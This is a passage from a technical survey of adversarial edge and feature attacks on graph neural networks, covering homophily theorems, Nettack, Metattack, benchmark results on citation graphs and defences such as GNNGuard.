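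### Theorem 2: when a same-class edge is the harmful one

Theorem 1 covers all the citation benchmarks, since their homophily is far above chance. When homophily is below chance, inserting an edge between nodes of the same class can be the harmful change instead. In a two-class graph where every edge joins nodes of different classes, a node's neighbours all belong to the other class, but their neighbours belong to its own, and a two-layer model can learn to rely on these more distant nodes. An attacker who links the target to a node of its own class places that node's neighbours, which belong to the other class, two edges from the target.

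The new neighbour's own features still favour the correct class, so the harm outweighs the help only if those features count for little. This requires both nodes to have many links. Theorem 2 keeps the setup of Theorem 1, including the correctly classified partner, but allows any h. It gives these conditions:

- If the target's degree d is at most C − 2, only changes that increase heterophily raise the attack loss, whatever the partner's degree.
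- If d is larger than C − 2 but d_a is less than (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), the same holds.
- If d is larger than C − 2 and d_a is at least (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), only changes that *reduce* heterophily raise the loss, provided that h is below a threshold:

h < (d_a(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)) / ((d + 1) C d_a)

The proof uses the existing calculation to find when λ_a + 1/(d + 1) becomes negative, because that reverses the sign of the effect. λ_a can be negative only if the partner's neighbourhood contains too few nodes of its own class. The term 1/(d + 1) comes from the partner's own features, which enter the target's first average. The theorem does not apply at h = (d − C + 1)/(dC), where λ is zero, because averaging then erases the class signal and no weights can recover it.

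The threshold is always below 1/C, so Theorem 2 does not contradict Theorem 1. With two classes and both nodes at degree 5, a same-class edge is harmful if h is below 0.3. With seven classes, the condition is much stricter. A same-class edge can harm a target of degree 10 only if the other node has degree at least 15. Even if both nodes have degree 20, h must be below 0.057, so almost every edge must join different classes.

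A partner with C − 1 links or fewer never meets the degree condition, so an attacker who prefers low-degree partners will mostly avoid this case. Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack with one change per target on a Facebook network and a patent graph, both with homophily near or below chance. Nearly all the partners it chose had one or two links, and none had more than five.

### Cross-class edges that do no harm

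Theorem 1 limits which changes can be harmful. Zhu and colleagues point out that its converse fails, because a change can reduce homophily without being an effective attack. In the theorem's uniform graph, every edge from the target to a correctly classified node of another class lowers the margin. Real graphs are less regular, and many cross-class edges in them have little or no effect.

The clearest example is an edge whose ends are both more than two links from the target. It lowers the graph's homophily, but a two-layer GCN with fixed weights gives the target the same scores as before.

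A partner's label may also not match its text. In the plain-mean model, suppose the partner belongs to the second topic but has a feature of +1, like a neural-networks paper that uses the vocabulary of theory. Linking it to the target with four like neighbours and one unlike neighbour raises the target's score from 0.667 to 0.714. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring the partner to be correctly classified. Zhu and colleagues suggest that for misclassified partners, the model's predicted label is a better guide than the true label.

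With more than two topics, the effect of a new link also depends on which topic it connects to. If the same target's one cross-class neighbour belongs to the strongest rival topic, and the model scores each topic by its share of the average, the margin is 0.667. A new link to that rival topic lowers the margin to 0.429, but a link to a third topic lowers it only to 0.571, because it dilutes the evidence without adding to the rival's score. Links between topics can even be useful evidence. If theory papers regularly cite papers on probabilistic methods and other papers do not, such a citation can help identify a theory paper. Wang, Guo and colleagues studied random graphs with many patterns of links between classes and found that the benefit of graph convolution depends on how different the classes' neighbourhoods are and on the square root of the average degree.

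An edge can lower the margin without changing the prediction. For the paper with 50 links, one insertion lowered the score from 0.608 to 0.577. An increase in the attack loss, which is what Theorem 1 addresses, is therefore a much weaker outcome than a misclassification.

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) proposes an attack loss that restricts the change in homophily, to test whether an attack can do serious damage while homophily stays nearly constant. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, this restriction would weaken the attacker, because every harmful change reduces homophily.

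### Attacks on words favour high-degree papers

An attacker who adds edges usually does more damage with low-degree nodes, whether the aim is to change one prediction or to lower accuracy across the graph. When the attacker changes the papers' words instead, high-degree papers can matter more. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, analysed an attacker who changes the papers' features but not the links. The attacker tries to shift the model's outputs across the whole graph as much as possible, with a limit on the total size of the changes. For a linear GCN, they proved that one optimal solution changes every paper's features in the same direction, by an amount proportional to √(degree + 1). A paper with 49 links therefore gets a change five times as large as a paper with one link.

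A paper's features spread along all its links, so changing the features of a heavily cited paper affects many others, whereas linking that paper to a target adds only one set of features to the many that the target aggregates. The direction of the feature change depends only on the trained weights, and how the change is distributed over papers depends only on their degrees.

Mafi and colleagues also derived a version for a single target, which replaces the square-root rule with the weight of each paper's features in the target's score. In a GCN, a low-degree neighbour usually has a larger weight than a high-degree one. The preference for high-degree papers therefore depends on the aim of shifting the whole graph's outputs, as well as on changing words rather than links.

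### What the linear models leave out

The nonlinear function between a real GCN's layers can weaken an attack. Suppose a hidden value at the target is 0.2 and the partner adds −0.5. A linear model passes on −0.3, but the GCN passes on 0, so the value drops by 0.2 instead of 0.5. A small change can also switch a hidden value on or off and alter which words matter. A linear formula does not capture either effect.

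On Cora-ML, Mafi and colleagues' formula, which is optimal for the linear problem, reduced a real GCN's accuracy by 57.4 percentage points. A 40-step gradient search with the same limit on total change reduced it by 76.2 points. The GCN's nonlinearity may not explain the whole difference, because the formula maximises the shift in the outputs rather than the number of errors.

The theorems also assume fixed weights, so they do not cover poisoning. One edge among almost 8,000 probably changes the learned weights very little unless it touches a labelled paper or one near it, but hundreds of edges could change them substantially. *Structack* trained the GCN after adding the links, so the result on degree does not depend on fixed weights.

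Theorem 1's largest omission for citation graphs is probably that neighbourhoods vary between nodes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* that most real graphs contain some nodes in homophilous surroundings and others in heterophilous ones. Theorem 1 gives every node the same mix of neighbours, which is impossible in a small neighbourhood. With five links, seven classes and h = 0.8, a node has one cross-class neighbour, which would have to be split evenly among six classes. The theorem therefore describes a typical neighbourhood, and individual papers can be much easier or harder to attack. Even so, its main prediction held in Zhu and colleagues' one-edge attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, where every effective change reduced homophily.

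The plain-mean model and both theorems are also unrealistic in that a paper's own features always identify its class. A classifier that ignored the graph would therefore make no mistakes, and no edge attack could affect it. Real abstracts are noisy, which is why averaging helps. A third theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers a model changed to give a node's own features more weight, but because the features are again perfect, the theorem cannot show how much accuracy the change would lose on real text.

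## Attack experiments and the accuracy they destroy

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, cut a GCN's accuracy on target papers in Cora-ML from 90% to 1%. Linking the targets to random papers on other topics cut accuracy only to 61%. Random cross-class links therefore reduce accuracy, but most of Nettack's effect comes from choosing the right changes.

### How Nettack chooses an edge

The attacker wants a graph on which a newly trained GCN will misclassify the target. A direct search would mean training a GCN for every possible set of changes. Nettack avoids this by attacking its linear surrogate, which computes topic scores as

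scores = Â² X W

X holds the papers' word vectors, W is a single table of learned weights, and Â is the table of aggregation weights from the GCN rule. Squaring Â gives the total weight that each paper's words have in another paper's scores after two layers.

Nettack trains the surrogate once, on the unaltered graph, and then keeps W fixed. The product XW contains each paper's score for each topic, computed only from that paper's words, so changing edges does not alter it. The target's final scores are a weighted sum of these word-based scores. A new edge therefore changes the final scores only through the weights in Â², which Nettack can update exactly.

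Nettack rates every possible change by the attack loss that would result, meaning the surrogate's margin with its sign reversed. The attack then runs as follows:

1. List the allowed changes. In a direct attack on edges, these are all the links that the attacker could add to the target or remove from it, provided that the graph still passes a test on its degrees.
2. Compute the loss after each change.
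3. Make the change with the highest loss.
4. Repeat on the altered graph until the budget runs out.
5. Train the real model on the final graph and check its prediction for the target.

Suppose a theory paper scores 2.0 for theory, 1.2 for neural networks and 1.1 for probabilistic methods, so its loss is −0.8. Linking it to a neural-networks paper would change the scores to 1.7, 1.5 and 1.1, for a loss of −0.2. Linking it instead to a paper on probabilistic methods would change them to 1.7, 1.2 and 1.4, for a loss of −0.3. Nettack adds the first link. Neural networks is now further ahead of the other wrong topics, so the next link will probably go to a neural-networks paper too.

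This procedure is greedy, so it takes the best single change each time and can miss a pair of edges that would do more damage together. By default, Nettack also considers changing words, and it makes whichever change raises the loss most. On Cora-ML, changing edges raised the surrogate's loss more than changing words did. With both allowed, the surrogate misclassified the target after about three changes on average.

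### A test of degrees that ignores topics

Nettack uses a statistical test to keep the degree distribution close to the original. In many networks, the number of nodes with d links falls roughly as d^(−α). Nettack estimates α from the n papers with at least d_min links:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d_i / (d_min − ½) )

It then compares the fit of a single curve to both the original and altered graphs with the fit of a separate curve to each. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, must stay below about 0.004. This limit is strict, because 95% of pairs of degree lists drawn independently from the same distribution would exceed it. However, the altered graph passes more easily than that percentage suggests, because it shares almost all its edges with the original.

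The test uses only the number of links each paper has. If two possible partners have three links each, it treats them identically, even if only one shares the target's topic. A second test allows a new word in a paper only if the word often occurs alongside the words already there, but it does not compare the texts of two linked papers. An edge between papers on different topics with no words in common can therefore pass, although a check of topics or shared words would flag it.

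### Results on Cora-ML and two other graphs

For each of five random splits, the experiment used 40 target papers that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. The results below are for poisoning.

Zügner and colleagues also attacked Column Network (CLN), another neural network that passes information along links, and DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone. The third dataset, PolBlogs, is a network of liberal and conservative US political blogs. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly.

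| Dataset | Model | No attack | Nettack | Gradient attack | Random cross-class links | Indirect Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
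| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Nettack did the most damage in every row. Its changes also worked on CLN and DeepWalk, although it chose them using a linear GCN.

The gradient attack estimates the effect of an edge from the slope of the loss. Because an edge is either present or absent, the slope can estimate this effect poorly, and for some edges it had the wrong sign. The attack was nearly as effective as Nettack against the GCN on Cora-ML, but much weaker on PolBlogs.

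The indirect version of Nettack changes five of the target's neighbours instead of the target itself and does much less harm. Oddly, DeepWalk classified far more PolBlogs targets correctly after this attack than before, and the paper does not explain why.

High degree gave little protection under this budget. Accuracy fell from 88% to 0.3% for targets with one to five links, and from 100% to 5% for those with more than 100 links, but the attacker could make more than 100 changes to each of these high-degree targets.

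Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora with a budget equal to the target's degree, rather than the degree plus two. GCN accuracy on the targets fell from 82.8% to 18.3%. The difference in budget matters most for papers with few links. For a paper with one link, it reduces the number of allowed changes from three to one.

### What class difference does by itself

The random cross-class links reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 29 percentage points, about a third of Nettack's 89. Nettack has an advantage in this comparison because it can also delete links and change words. DeepWalk ignores words, so only changes to links affect its accuracy. The random links reduced DeepWalk's accuracy on Cora-ML by 36 points and Nettack reduced it by 80, so the random links did 45% as much damage, compared with 47% on Citeseer.

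Connecting nodes with different labels thus accounts for between a third and half of the damage. The rest comes from what else Nettack does, mainly selecting which nodes to connect.

The plain-mean model suggests one reason why the choice matters so much. With two classes, d + 2 cross-class links always change the prediction, but Cora-ML has seven classes. Suppose a target has four neighbours on its own topic and one on another. Five papers in the average, including the target, then support the correct topic, and the budget allows seven new links. If these are spread evenly over the six other topics, the largest of those topics has only about two papers in the average, and the prediction stays the same. If all seven go to the topic that already has one neighbour, that topic outnumbers the correct one by eight to five, and the prediction changes.

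PolBlogs has only two classes, so every random cross-class link connects a node to the same wrong class. The GCN lost 57 points to random links on PolBlogs, almost twice its loss on Cora-ML. However, CLN and DeepWalk each lost about the same amount on both graphs, so the number of classes is at most part of the explanation.

The choice of targets probably also helped the random baseline. A quarter of the targets had the lowest margins among correctly classified papers, so even scattered links may have been enough to get them misclassified. The table shows a GCN trained on the unaltered graph already misclassified 10% of the targets.

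### Metattack: lowering accuracy across the graph

Nettack changes the prediction for one paper at a time. In 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* introduced a poisoning attack, usually called Metattack, that changes only edges and is designed to make the model misclassify as many papers as possible.

Metattack accounts for how the new edges will affect the trained weights, whereas Nettack keeps the weights W fixed. Training usually adjusts the weights to fit a given graph. Metattack also adjusts the graph, calculating how a small change in each link would affect the model's errors after training.

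To do so, it follows the training process step by step. If θ_t stands for the weights after t steps and α now stands for the learning rate, each step of ordinary gradient descent is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇ L_train(θ_t, A)

Every training step uses the graph A, so changing a link changes the whole sequence of weights. Metattack differentiates through all the steps to get a *meta-gradient*, which combines the link's effect on the predictions when the final weights are held fixed with its effect on those weights.

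The attacker does not know the labels of the papers whose classification it wants to disrupt. One version of Metattack therefore tries to raise the error on the labelled papers, on the assumption that a model with high error on these will also do badly on the rest. Another version first trains a model to guess the missing labels and then tries to make the poisoned model disagree with the guesses.

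In either version, Metattack adds or removes the edge with the best estimated effect, recalculates and repeats. The search is greedy because there are too many combinations to test. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, which gives almost 8 trillion possible sets of two changes. Metattack uses the same degree test as Nettack and also leaves no paper without edges. Its estimates have the same weakness as those of the gradient attack on single targets, because both treat edges as if they could have fractional strength.

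Full meta-gradients take a lot of time and memory, so *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* also describes versions that need less of both. The simplest trains the surrogate, then takes the gradient with respect to the edges while holding the final weights fixed, which omits the edges' effect on training.

In the experiments, small changes to the graph consistently caused a large drop in GCN accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. The changes also harmed models that learn from the links without labels. Where the attacked networks did worse than a model that ignores the graph, the links had helped classification before the attack but made it less accurate afterward.

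This result fits the homophily explanation but does not prove it. The neighbours' words may have become misleading, the model may have learned worse weights, or both. The graph as a whole could also stay strongly homophilous. Adding 400 cross-class links to Cora-ML, about 5% of the total, would lower *h* only from 0.78 to 0.75.

### A larger benchmark with different targets

The early studies used different datasets, targets and model settings, so their results are hard to compare. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tested six published attacks under the same conditions. They used 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to choose good settings for the models and 98,960 for the attacks.

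Ngo and colleagues mainly criticize how targets are chosen. Many studies copied the selection of 40 papers used for Nettack, which ignores degree and so may include few papers with many links. Ngo and colleagues instead used 50 papers that the model had classified correctly before the attack: ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, plus ten chosen at random. They repeated each test three times on each of five splits, with budgets of one to five edges regardless of the target's degree.

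The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified on Cora.

| Attack | One edge, evasion | One edge, poisoning | Two edges, poisoning | Five edges, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 63.2 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 65.1 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
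| Simple heuristic | 13.2 | 15.5 | 23.3 | 34.7 |

One edge was enough to change the prediction for almost a third of the targets, and two were enough for about half. Most of the differences between the published attacks are smaller than the variation between runs, so their order in the table is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

The researchers designed the simple heuristic as a baseline. It needs no surrogate model and chooses at random between adding and deleting an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of papers and connects the target to the paper in the sample with the most links. To delete one, it cuts the target's link to the neighbour with the largest word total, counting both that neighbour's words and those of its own neighbours.

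The heuristic does not take topics into account, so it does not replace Nettack's random cross-class baseline. Most of the links it adds on Cora will cross topics by chance, but about half of its changes are deletions. It also tends to choose partners with many links, and a GCN gives those partners little weight. With one change, it did no better against the poisoned GCN than random changes, which caused the model to misclassify 15.3% of targets.

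Poisoning did slightly more damage than evasion on Cora, even though it is harder for the attacker. Part of the difference may come from retraining, because the targets are papers the original model classified correctly, and a retrained model may misclassify a few borderline ones even without an attack.

The benchmark confirms that papers with few links are more vulnerable. Averaged over four models and three strong attacks on Cora, the misclassification rate was 88% for papers with one link, 61% for those with five and 31% for those with ten. Above ten links, the rates varied widely and did not fall steadily. For the targets with the most links in the three citation graphs, rates ranged from 5% to 28%, depending on the attack.

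Ngo and colleagues conclude that ignoring degree makes attacks appear stronger and GNNs more fragile than they are. Their conclusion is reasonable for a fixed budget, but Nettack succeeded on 95% of targets with more than 100 links when its budget grew with degree. The two studies disagree about well-connected papers mainly because they allow different numbers of changes. The new selection of targets isn't typical either, since a fifth of them are the best-connected papers that the model classified correctly.

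Using tuned instead of fixed model settings also changed the misclassification rate by an average of 15 percentage points for one attack on one type of GNN. The benchmark's dataset table pairs the node counts of the full Cora and CiteSeer graphs with the edge counts of the smaller versions, so it is unclear which versions the experiments used.

The largest citation graph, ogbn-arxiv, was too big for most of the attacks. Nettack's search took about 0.4 seconds per target on Cora but about 21 minutes on ogbn-arxiv. SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target, could run in full. One edge caused a GCN to misclassify 37% of targets, and five edges caused it to misclassify 59%, compared with 26% and 61% on Cora under evasion. These figures come from a single split, but they provide no evidence that papers in the larger graph are safer, even though those papers have more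 links on average.

### GNNGuard and graphs without homophily

Ngo and colleagues also attacked GNNs with built-in defences. GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of links between papers with dissimilar features and removes the weakest links, was the most effective defence on the citation graphs. In evasion attacks on Cora, GNNGuard misclassified 6.8% of targets after Nettack changed one edge, compared with 29.6% for the plain GCN. Across the three citation graphs and all the attacks, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate rose from about 5% with one edge to about 18% with five.

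GNNGuard prevented most of the damage by ignoring dissimilar neighbours, which supports the homophily explanation. But the attackers chose their edges without accounting for GNNGuard, and an attack designed for it might do better.

GRAND is a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the data. On Cora, one edge chosen by the simple heuristic caused it to misclassify 34% of targets under evasion, about twice the average for all the attacks. Attacks tuned to a GCN surrogate can therefore transfer poorly, so a low success rate against a defence may partly reflect the choice of surrogate.

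The benchmark includes two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are Wikipedia pages and whose edges are links between them. One new edge can do heavy damage on these graphs too, which suggests that homophily is not the only source of vulnerability. Under evasion, FGA, a gradient attack, caused GCN to misclassify 62.4% of targets on both graphs, more than twice its rate on Cora, though Nettack caused only 3.1% to be misclassified on Chameleon and 1.9% on Squirrel. Averaged over the attacks and undefended models, one edge did more damage on the heterophilous graphs than on the citation graphs (34% against 28%), while five edges did less (47% against 52%).

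These results are surprising because pages have roughly 30 links on average in Chameleon and 80 in Squirrel, so one new neighbour would have little influence on a plain mean. One possible reason is that the researchers used tuning to choose whether the GCN combined neighbours by a sum, a mean or a maximum. With a maximum, a single neighbour can determine a value however many others there are. The researchers did not report which classes the harmful edges joined, so the benchmark does not show whether those edges raised or lowered homophily. It does show that a GNN can be fragile on a graph with little homophily, although tests with Nettack alone would have suggested the opposite.

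GNNGuard's result on Chameleon also shows the limits of the success measure. No attack changed any prediction, because the defence had removed every link in the graph. The model therefore lost whatever the graph could contribute, but this loss does not appear in the attack results because the benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack.

### What a real attacker could do

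Zügner and colleagues were thinking of spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews, who can create or hijack accounts and make many connections from them. Citation graphs are a convenient test case, but an attacker would gain less from changing a paper's predicted topic. All the experiments here used stored benchmark data and models the researchers had trained themselves. They measure the damage an attacker with certain powers could do to such models, not how often anyone attacks a system in use.

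Assuming that the attacker knows the whole graph is more realistic for citations than for private social networks, since reference lists and abstracts are often public, but the attacker may not know which papers the operator labelled for training. Nettack still did substantial damage when given only the 10% of Cora-ML closest to the target, though it needed more changes. The indirect version needed about 75% of the graph.

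The budgets are harder to judge because Cora-ML includes only citations between its own papers, while a real reference list also cites many papers outside the dataset. Six extra references might go unnoticed in a list of forty. A classifier that used all forty would also have more genuine neighbours to average, so the six false ones would have less effect. A human reader might notice that the extra references were off topic, which Nettack's degree test does not check.

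The least realistic assumption is that an attacker can link the target to any paper in the graph. Most of the experiments allow this and treat links as undirected, but authors control only which papers they cite, not which papers cite them. Once both papers are in print, adding or deleting a link would require changing a published reference list or the database itself.

Authors who wanted to change the predicted topic of their own paper could add references to earlier papers before publication. This is close to a direct Nettack attack that only inserts edges. Changing the predicted topic of someone else's paper would require a different kind of attack, writing new papers that cite it, which adds nodes as well as edges. This would fail against a classifier that combined each paper's words only with those of the papers it cites, because the target paper would not cite the new ones.

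## Statistics of the edges that attacks insert

When an attack targets a single paper in a citation graph, almost every harmful edge it inserts leads to a paper on another topic. That paper usually has few links and shares few words with the target, and any of these properties could account for the damage. Metattack, which is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph, inserts edges that cross topics only a little more often than random edges would.

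### Metattack's edges look almost ordinary

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* includes a table that groups Metattack's changes to Cora-ML by type and class and gives each group as a percentage of all changes.

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Deletion | 15.3 | 3.9 |

About 87% of the changes either inserted a cross-class edge or deleted a same-class one, as the homophily explanation predicts. But random changes would produce a similar pattern, so the class counts do little to explain why these particular edges did so much damage. Of the inserted edges, 88% joined different classes. If the seven classes were equal in size, 86% of random pairs of papers would also belong to different classes, and the figure for Cora-ML is probably a few points lower because its classes are unequal. Of the deleted edges, 80%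 joined papers of the same class, as do 78% of all the edges in the graph.

The paper also compares the inserted edges with ordinary ones in three other ways:

- the distance between the two papers before the attack linked them, compared with the distance between all pairs of papers
- edge betweenness, which measures how many of the graph's shortest paths run through an edge
- the degrees of the two papers.

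None of the three clearly separates the inserted edges from the rest. Metattack tended slightly to connect papers that were far apart and had few links.

The classes of the papers an edge joins explain little of the damage an attack does, as a baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") shows. For each change, DICE chooses at random between deleting a same-class edge and inserting a cross-class one, using the true labels of all the papers. With changes equal to 5% of Cora-ML's edges, DICE raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 18.0%, and Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Metattack's increase was more than five times as large, although both attacks lower the graph's homophily *h* from 0.78 to about 0.76 if the percentages in the table hold at this budget.

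Another experiment suggests that the extra damage comes from training on the altered graph. A GCN trained on the original graph had an accuracy of 85% on that graph and 83% after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. A GCN trained on the altered graph had an accuracy of only 52% on the original one.

Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came through training. The original weights should have done much worse on the altered graph if misleading neighbours at prediction time were the main problem. Misleading neighbours may still matter indirectly, by distorting what the model learns from the labelled papers. In that case, an edge's effect depends on how it changes the weights, which can't be determined from the classes or degrees of the two papers it connects.

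### Papers with no words in common

The contrast is clearer in the words of the linked papers. If two papers each contain five vocabulary words and share two, they contain eight different words in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

Wu and colleagues plotted histograms of this similarity for linked papers before and after a gradient attack on the graph they call Cora-ML. The original links rarely joined papers with no words in common. The attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with low similarity, and Nettack had the same effect.

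One target, node 200, had three links. Wu and colleagues allowed Nettack to change both links and words, but it changed only links. It deleted the link to node 1582, whose similarity to the target was 0.113, and added links to nodes 1762 and 350. The target's original neighbours all shared some of its words, but after the attack two of its four neighbours, the newly linked ones, shared none. Wu and colleagues do not give the topics of these papers, so the example shows that the words differed but not whether the classes did.

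Wu and colleagues also tested whether edges between dissimilar papers caused the damage. They chose the paper that the GCN classified correctly with the highest score and attacked it with Nettack, after which the GCN gave a wrong topic a probability of 0.998. They then retrained the model on the attacked graph with a learnable weight for each edge, and it predicted the correct topic with a probability of 0.912. The new model had learned low weights for most of the edges between dissimilar papers, and every edge with zero similarity at this target was one that Nettack had added. This is good evidence for one paper, though a paper with such a high score before the attack is not typical. Wu and colleagues later built a filter that removes edges with low similarity.

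The histograms show that inserted edges differ from real citations, but not that the attack favours dissimilar papers over other possible partners, because they don't include random pairs of papers for comparison. Random pairs also tend to have few words in common. If each paper contained 20 of the 1,433 vocabulary words, and all words were equally common, about three quarters of random pairs would share none. The true fraction is probably lower, because some words appear in many papers. Even so, an attacker who ignored the text would also add many edges with low similarity.

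### One change per target

Zhu and colleagues examined attacks on single nodes in a simpler setting, using Nettack to make one change to each target's edges. They drew three random sets of 60 targets from each graph. The table covers only the changes they counted as effective on targets that the GCN had classified correctly. Besides the citation graphs, it includes the Facebook network (FB100, two classes) and the patent graph (Snap, five classes). The last two columns give the share of changes that increased heterophily, first by the nodes' true classes and then by the classes that a GCN predicted for them on the unaltered graph.

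| Graph | Effective changes | Insertions | More heterophily, true classes | More heterophily, predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

On the three citation graphs, the attack inserted 423 edges and deleted one, and every change increased heterophily. Unlike Metattack's counts, these differ greatly from what chance would produce. Nodes chosen at random to connect to the target would share its class at least a seventh of the time on Cora and at least a third of the time on PubMed.

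"Effective" probably means that a change lowered the target's margin, not that it changed the prediction. Before the attack, the GCN correctly classified roughly 150 of the 180 Cora targets (about 83%), so nearly every eligible target is in the count. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one Nettack edge caused a GCN to misclassify only about a third of targets on Cora.

### True class and predicted class

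The FB100 result doesn't fit the simple account, because only half of the effective edges joined nodes of different true classes, about what random choice would give with two classes of similar size. But all of them joined nodes with different *predicted* classes. Since FB100 has only two classes, the other half of the partners must have been nodes from the target's class that the GCN had assigned to the opposite one.

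Nettack's surrogate model computes class scores only from features and links, so it does not use the true class of the node being linked to. If the trained weights give that node a high score for a class other than the target's, the new edge pulls the target towards that class, even if the score is mistaken. The harmful edges are therefore those to nodes that the model places in another class.

In citation graphs, the model usually predicts a paper's topic correctly, so the difference between a node's true class and its predicted class is easy to miss. On FB100, the GCN classified only about 56% of the targets correctly before the attack, so a node's true class is a poor indicator of what it adds to a neighbour's sum.

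The perfect score for predicted classes is less surprising because the predictions came from a GCN much like the surrogate that Nettack used to select the edges. An edge that lowers the surrogate's margin usually connects nodes that a similar model assigns to different classes. The result therefore does not show that a very different model would also assign the endpoints of these edges to different classes.

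Predicted classes might also explain some of the same-class edges that Metattack inserted, which made up 9.4% of its changes. The version in the first table uses predicted labels for most papers, so some of these edges may have joined papers that the surrogate assigned to different classes.

### Why gradients favour cross-class insertions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking Graph Structure?*, explain the preference for such edges with a small model. A target has n₁ neighbours in class 1 and n₂ in class 2, with n₁ larger. The model's confidence in class 1 is the share of neighbours in that class, n₁/(n₁ + n₂). An attacker who follows gradients asks how much this confidence would fall after a tiny change, δ, in the strength of an edge. Only two kinds of change lower it:

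- Adding an edge of strength δ to a class 2 node gives n₁/(n₁ + n₂ + δ).
- Weakening an edge to a class 1 node by δ gives (n₁ − δ)/(n₁ + n₂ − δ).

For very small δ, the first change lowers the confidence at a rate of n₁/(n₁ + n₂)² and the second at a rate of n₂/(n₁ + n₂)². With four neighbours in class 1 and one in class 2, the rates are 0.16 and 0.04, so the gradient for the insertion is four times as large. The attacker changes whichever edge has the largest gradient, so it keeps inserting cross-class edges.

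The gradient applies the plain-mean argument for insertion to fractions of an edge, and this overstates the advantage of insertion. Inserting a whole edge lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.667, and deleting one lowers it to 0.75, so the insertion does less than three times as much damage. If the target has two neighbours in class 1 and one in class 2, the gradient for insertion is twice as large as the gradient for deletion, yet either change lowers the confidence to 0.5. A high proportion of insertions may therefore partly reflect how gradient attacks estimate damage.

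The model also treats all class 2 nodes as equally harmful, so it cannot explain why an attacker prefers some of them. The revised version of the paper, *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, claims that Metattack and similar methods use almost their whole budget on cross-class insertions, but the Metattack paper's own figure for Cora-ML was 71%.

### Measuring the noise of an edge

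To compare individual partners, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, define the "noise" of a possible edge. For a fixed target *u*, they rank each partner *v* by

noise(u, v) = −Σ p_u(c) ln p_v(c) / √(d_v + 2)

Here p_u(c) and p_v(c) are the probabilities that a GCN gives class *c* for the target u and its partner v, and d_v is the partner's degree before the attack. The numerator is large when the GCN gives the partner a high probability of belonging to a class that has a low probability for the target. The denominator reflects the smaller weight that a GCN gives to a neighbour with many links.

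Suppose there are two topics and the GCN gives the target a 0.9 probability of belonging to theory. The table shows the noise of three possible partners.

| Partner's probability of theory | Partner's links | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.39 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 1.31 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 |

The GCN assigns all three partners to the other topic, but the first edge has nearly four times as much noise as the third.

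Fang and colleagues tested the measure with evasion attacks on 1,000 random papers from each of three citation graphs. Each attack could only insert edges, at most as many as the target already had. Ranking edges by noise ignores the target's existing neighbours, but adding the top-ranked edges still succeeded against a GCN on 75% of targets in Cora, 62% in Citeseer and 91% in PubMed. Nettack, which computes the effect of each change on the target, succeeded on 90%, 83% and 97%.

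The strongest version of the attack uses noise only to make a shortlist of ten candidates for each edge in the budget. It then searches for the combination that lowers the target's score most, and it succeeded on 97%, 95% and 98% of targets. It did better than Nettack even though it looked at far fewer edges, though part of the advantage may come from its surrogate, a full GCN like the model under attack. The partners it chose had these properties:

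| Property | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target's own class | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| In the target's second most likely class | 31.3% | 35.5% | 88.9% |
| In another class | 68.7% | 64.4% | 11.1% |
| Average links per partner | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average links per paper in the graph | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
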